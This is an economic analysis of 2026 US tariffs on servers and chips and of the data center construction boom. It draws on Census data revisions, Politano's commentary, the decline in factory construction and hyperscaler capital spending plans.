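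The original exemption lost its purpose on February 20, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law Trump had relied on did not let him impose tariffs. He replaced those tariffs with a temporary 10 percent tariff under another law, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). Nation Thailand (2026) reported that the new tariff exempted "certain electronics".

On July 24, new tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent took effect on 60 economies that the administration accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labor. *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* (Hsiao, 2026) lists electronics exporters, a much wider group than server makers, among those affected.

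A separate 25 percent tariff on advanced chips has been in force since January 2026. It exempts chips for US data centers, though CCIA says the exemption covers only facilities above 100 megawatts. The Commerce Department was due to report on the market for these chips by July 1, and the report could lead Trump to change the exemption. The department had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In October, CCIA said the exemption was still under review.

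The administration is also preparing a broader chip tariff that could cover servers and laptops, according to the Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops*. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that Lutnick said it would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the US. In 2025, Politano considered a similar plan the most likely and expected it to exempt "everything important", because large manufacturers such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC already had US projects to cite.

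On November 25, 2026, the US Trade Representative proposed another set of tariffs on 14 economies it accuses of excess manufacturing capacity. The proposed rates include 15 percent for Taiwan and up to 35 percent for Vietnam, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). The Trade Representative has not yet made a finding on Mexico, and none of these tariffs is in effect. Hearings begin on January 25, 2027.

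The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) reported in *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* that the proposal for Taiwan would exempt servers, computer parts and chips. But it would tax power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers shipped separately, unless they are for civil aircraft. A company could import a complete AI server without paying the new tariff, but would have to pay it on a replacement power supply.

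## 2026: data centers overtake offices while other building slows

Between newsletter articles, Politano posted short updates as data center construction set new records. The annual rate of spending passed $40 billion in June 2025 and reached nearly $51 billion in April 2026. Six months later it was $105.2 billion, although part of that jump comes from a revision to the data. Total construction spending fell over the past year.

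### The records Politano reported

The Strategy Stack's *Data Center Boom* describes two of Politano's posts from 2025. One showed that spending in June had risen 28 percent in a year and 190 percent since ChatGPT's release. The other showed that spending on data centers had almost reached spending on offices. Reuters' *US data center build hits record as AI demand surges* (2025) gave the same $40 billion rate for June, based on a Bank of America Institute report.

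In Apricitas Economics' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (February 2026), Politano put the annual rate of data center construction spending above $42 billion. He wrote that growth had slowed over the previous six months, though spending was still up more than 18 percent from a year earlier. Traders Union's *U.S. data center construction soars to record $51 billion a year* summarizes his post on the April figure, which was up 28 percent from a year earlier and 268 percent since ChatGPT's release.

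The February article's "more than 300% increase" since ChatGPT's release doesn't fit his other percentages. His posts on June 2025 and April 2026 both imply a starting rate of about $13.8 billion. The $42 billion rate is about three times that, an increase of about 200 percent. He may have meant that spending was 300 percent of its earlier level.

As of August 2026, Politano had published no newsletter article since May 3, so his articles predate most of the year's surge.

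### How much of the surge comes from revisions?

Axios (2026) reported that data center construction spending ran at an annual rate of more than $75 billion in July. Downing (2026) reported the August rate in *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*, and Peck reported that in October the rate passed $100 billion for the first time.

| Month | Annual rate in early reports | Increase in a year |
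|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over $40 billion | 28% |
| October 2025 | over $42 billion | 18% |
| December 2025 | $45 billion | nearly 30% |
| April 2026 | nearly $51 billion | 28% |
| July 2026 | over $75 billion | nearly 60% |
| August 2026 | $85 billion | 73% |
| October 2026 | $105.2 billion | 94% |

The Census Bureau's annual revision came between the April and July reports, so the first four rows aren't directly comparable with the last three.

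Construction Owners' *Data Centers Overtake Office Construction* (2026) put the annualized rate of US data center construction spending at $46.9 billion in January 2026. In December, EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) reported that the rate had risen by $49.7 billion since the start of the year, to $105.2 billion. That implies a January rate of $55.5 billion, 18 percent more than the original figure.

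The revision to the October 2025 figure was even larger. It raised the figure by almost 30 percent, from about $42 billion in the early data to about $54 billion, the starting point implied by a 93.9 percent increase to $105.2 billion.

Construction spending as a whole changed much less. Batten's *U.S. Construction Spending Slipped in September but Rebounded in October* put the total for September 2025 at $2,164.3 billion. The U.S. Census Bureau now puts it at $2,245.8 billion, about 4 percent higher.

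Politano's April 2026 figure was also too low. Obando (2026), in *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September*, cites a calculation by the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors that spending had grown at an annualized rate of 217 percent since May. That is growth of about 47 percent in the four months to September, which puts May at roughly $66 billion. Spending rose every month from January to May, so the revised April figure must be between $55.5 billion and $66 billion. The revision accounts for between about $5 billion and $15 billion of the apparent $54 billion increase from April to October.

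Most of the surge is therefore real growth in spending. Anirban Basu, the trade group's chief economist, pointed out that spending had risen by at least 8 percent in each of the five months to October. At that pace, it would reach two and a half times its starting level in a year. The rate of spending in October was already more than seven times the rate when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The revision also removes most of the slowdown Politano described in late 2025. In the data he had in February, the annual rate rose only about 5 percent between June and October 2025. The later reports imply that it rose around 15 percent in three months, from about $47 billion in July to $54 billion in October. Growth slowed only briefly after that, with the rate reaching $55.5 billion in January.

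### When data centers overtook offices

Early reports said that spending on data center construction overtook spending on office construction at the end of 2025. Sherwood News' *America is officially spending more on building data centers than offices* (2026) put December spending at an annual rate of $45 billion for data centers and $44 billion for offices. Business Report's *How the data center boom is reshaping commercial real estate*, citing Bloomberg, put spending for the month at $3.57 billion for data centers and $3.49 billion for offices.

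Peck's chart, based on the data available in December 2026, shows data centers overtaking offices in April 2025. The revision most likely explains the different date, since it raised the data center figure for October 2025 by about $12 billion. The gap between the two had been small, so this was enough to move the date by months.

Politano wrote in a 2025 post that data centers were nearly level with offices. That was correct on the figures he had, but data centers were already ahead on the revised figures.

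Data centers also overtook offices in large part because office building declined. Peck's chart shows office construction peaking at an annual rate of $72.9 billion in February 2020, just before the pandemic sent office workers home. By October 2026 it had fallen 37 percent, to $45.9 billion. If office construction had stayed at its peak, data centers would not have overtaken it until around July 2026.

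### The end of the factory boom

Politano also covered the previous building boom, which was in factories. In *America's Industrial Transition* (2023), he reported record spending on semiconductor plants and other technology factories while the rest of manufacturing slowed.

Spending on factory construction rose from an annual rate of $73.5 billion in November 2020 to $240.1 billion in August 2024. GlobeSt (2026) printed these figures as millions of dollars, but they must be billions, because Politano's February 2026 article puts spending on electrical and electronics factories alone at $95 billion a year.

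The economist Dean Baker connects the factory construction boom to three laws passed under President Biden: the infrastructure law, the CHIPS Act, which subsidized semiconductor plants, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidized clean energy. In *Factory Construction Down Again in April*, Baker found that spending in April 2026 was close to 27 percent below its peak. For May, he put the drop at almost 25 percent, which would mean an annual rate of about $180 billion.

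In a press release that Construction Dive quoted, Basu attributed the decline to companies finishing the huge projects that the CHIPS Act had supported and to trade policy discouraging new ones. The first is more likely to be the original cause, because spending peaked in August 2024, months before the 2025 tariffs. The tariffs can't have started the decline, though they may have made it worse.

Manufacturers' announcements did not lead to enough new construction to reverse the slowdown. GlobeSt cites a Financial Times report that 84 manufacturers had announced more than $900 billion of construction plans.

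Factory production can rise while factory construction falls. Politano reports that US semiconductor output grew more than 15 percent in the year to early 2026, partly because companies had completed many of the subsidized plants. Workers who build factories are faring worse. In January 2026, Politano published an article on job losses in manufacturing, construction and other blue-collar industries, the first such losses since the early pandemic.

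### Power plants and the grid

Data centers need new power supplies, but investment in the electricity system has grown unevenly. In Apricitas Economics' *America's Electricity Gap* (2026), Politano found that real investment in power generation had more than doubled since 2020, to a record. Solar, wind and other alternative sources accounted for all the recent growth, while investment in gas, coal and nuclear plants had been flat for four years. Investment in transmission and distribution equipment also hit a record at the start of 2026, but then dropped to its 2023 level.

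These figures aren't the same as the Census Bureau's figures for power construction. Poleg explains in *The Buildout That Broke Away* that the Census category also includes pipelines and storage for natural gas and crude oil. A change in the Census total could therefore have little to do with electricity.

By September 2026, Seattle DJC's *Data centers mask building slowdown* (2026) described both data centers and electric power projects as booming. In May, Politano had worried that record power investment was still too low for the growth in demand. Americans' electricity use had risen more in two years than in the previous 15 combined. He thought the country would have needed more power even without AI, because of new factories, electric vehicles and electric heating.

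### A small but growing share of construction

Data centers still made up only 2.3 percent of US construction in April, according to The Real Deal's *Despite headwinds, data center construction hits record* (2026). The article also reported that private spending on data centers had overtaken public spending on transportation, including airports and mass transit, for the first time.

By October the share was about 4.8 percent, if total construction stayed near its September rate of $2,186.1 billion. Some of the increase since April comes from the revision, but the share has grown fast.

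Construction Owners called the December 2025 rate of $45 billion "modest compared to total construction nationwide." In the same article, Politano said only that data centers were starting to overtake all other office buildings. Zack Fritz, an economist at Associated Builders and Contractors, said data centers were a slightly smaller category than warehouses. Data center spending has since more than doubled, so his comparison is probably out of date.

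Politano took a similar view of the wider economy in his February article, writing that the AI boom supported growth but was "nowhere near entirely" driving it.

Data centers have not made up for the decline in other building. Total construction in September 2026 was 2.7 percent lower than a year earlier. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026) found that private construction other than data centers had fallen by about $88 billion at an annual rate in the year to August. Data center construction rose by about $36 billion over the same period, offsetting two-fifths of the drop.

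The boom may have contributed to the drop by competing for workers and materials, but the spending figures can't show whether it did. Ken Simonson of the Associated General Contractors said other projects were "being held back" (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*).

### Why spending rose while capacity under construction fell

The real estate company CBRE measures data centers by the power they will be able to supply to their computers. Sherwood News reports that, by CBRE's count, capacity under construction fell from 6.35 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 5.99 gigawatts at the end of 2025, though Sherwood printed the figures as megawatts. According to Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, this was the first decline in five years. Yet spending on data center construction rose during 2025 in Census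 Bureau data.

Both can be true, because CBRE counts unfinished capacity on one date and the Census Bureau counts work done over a period. Suppose builders begin a year with 6 gigawatts under construction, finish 5 gigawatts and start another 4.6. The amount under construction falls to 5.6 gigawatts, even if they did more work than in any previous year.

Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a finding by the research company Sightline that a record of nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025. The article covers the global market, so this figure can't simply be subtracted from CBRE's, but it suggests that many projects left the count because builders had finished them.

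Higher costs per megawatt can also raise spending. Allianz's *Big beautiful data centers* estimates that the 6.4 gigawatts under construction at the end of 2024 represented about $74 billion of construction spending, or $11.6 million per megawatt. The capacity under construction fell by about 6 percent in 2025, so a rise of about 6 percent in the cost per megawatt would have kept its total value the same.

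Costs per square foot rose far more than that. Guckes and Bell (2026), in *February 2026 Data Center Report*, found that average data center costs rose 70 percent in 2025, to $1,033 per square foot. But a building that packs more computing power into each square foot needs more wiring and cooling, so its cost per square foot can rise sharply while its cost per megawatt changes little.

Guckes and Bell also found that companies started $77.7 billion of data center projects in 2025, including $44.4 billion in the last three months. Most of the work on the projects started in those three months would fall in 2026 or later, which helps explain the surge in 2026. If half the work is done in the first year, as is usual for large projects, they would add about $22 billion of spending over the following year.

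But a rush of new projects at the end of 2025 should also have raised CBRE's year-end count. CBRE and ConstructConnect, which published the report by Guckes and Bell, may track different sets of projects. Sherwood attributes the decline in CBRE's count to slow permitting and supply problems rather than weak demand. Spending nearly doubled in 2026, after the count fell, which supports the view that demand was not weak.

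### The hyperscalers' plans for 2026

In February 2026, Politano expected capital expenditure by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft to "comfortably exceed" $600 billion that year, up from $370 billion in 2025. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta more than $115 billion.

In October, US data center construction ran at an annual rate equal to about a sixth of that $600 billion. The two figures cover different spending, because the companies' totals are worldwide and other developers build many of the data centers they use. When a developer builds a data center and leases it to Microsoft, the Census Bureau counts the construction, but the developer, not Microsoft, pays for it.

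The companies had committed $969 billion, including $662 billion for data center leases that had not yet begun, according to a Moody's analysis cited by Fortune (2026). They pay for much of the expansion with cash from their businesses and have started issuing bonds to cover the rest.

Fortune also reports that the analyst Hertz-Shargel and his team forecast that growth in the largest developers' capital expenditure would slow in 2026 for the first time since 2023, to 58 percent of the previous year's growth. He attributes this partly to Google and Meta choosing to power their data centers from the grid instead of independent power plants. Spending would still rise under this forecast, and a shift away from independent plants wouldn't necessarily mean fewer data centers.

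Politano saw revenue as the larger uncertainty. Technology companies' earnings had recovered from their 2022 and 2023 lows, but most companies' revenue was not accelerating nearly as much as their AI investment. He still saw "no signs of slowing down", because most AI companies had other profitable businesses and could easily raise more money from investors.
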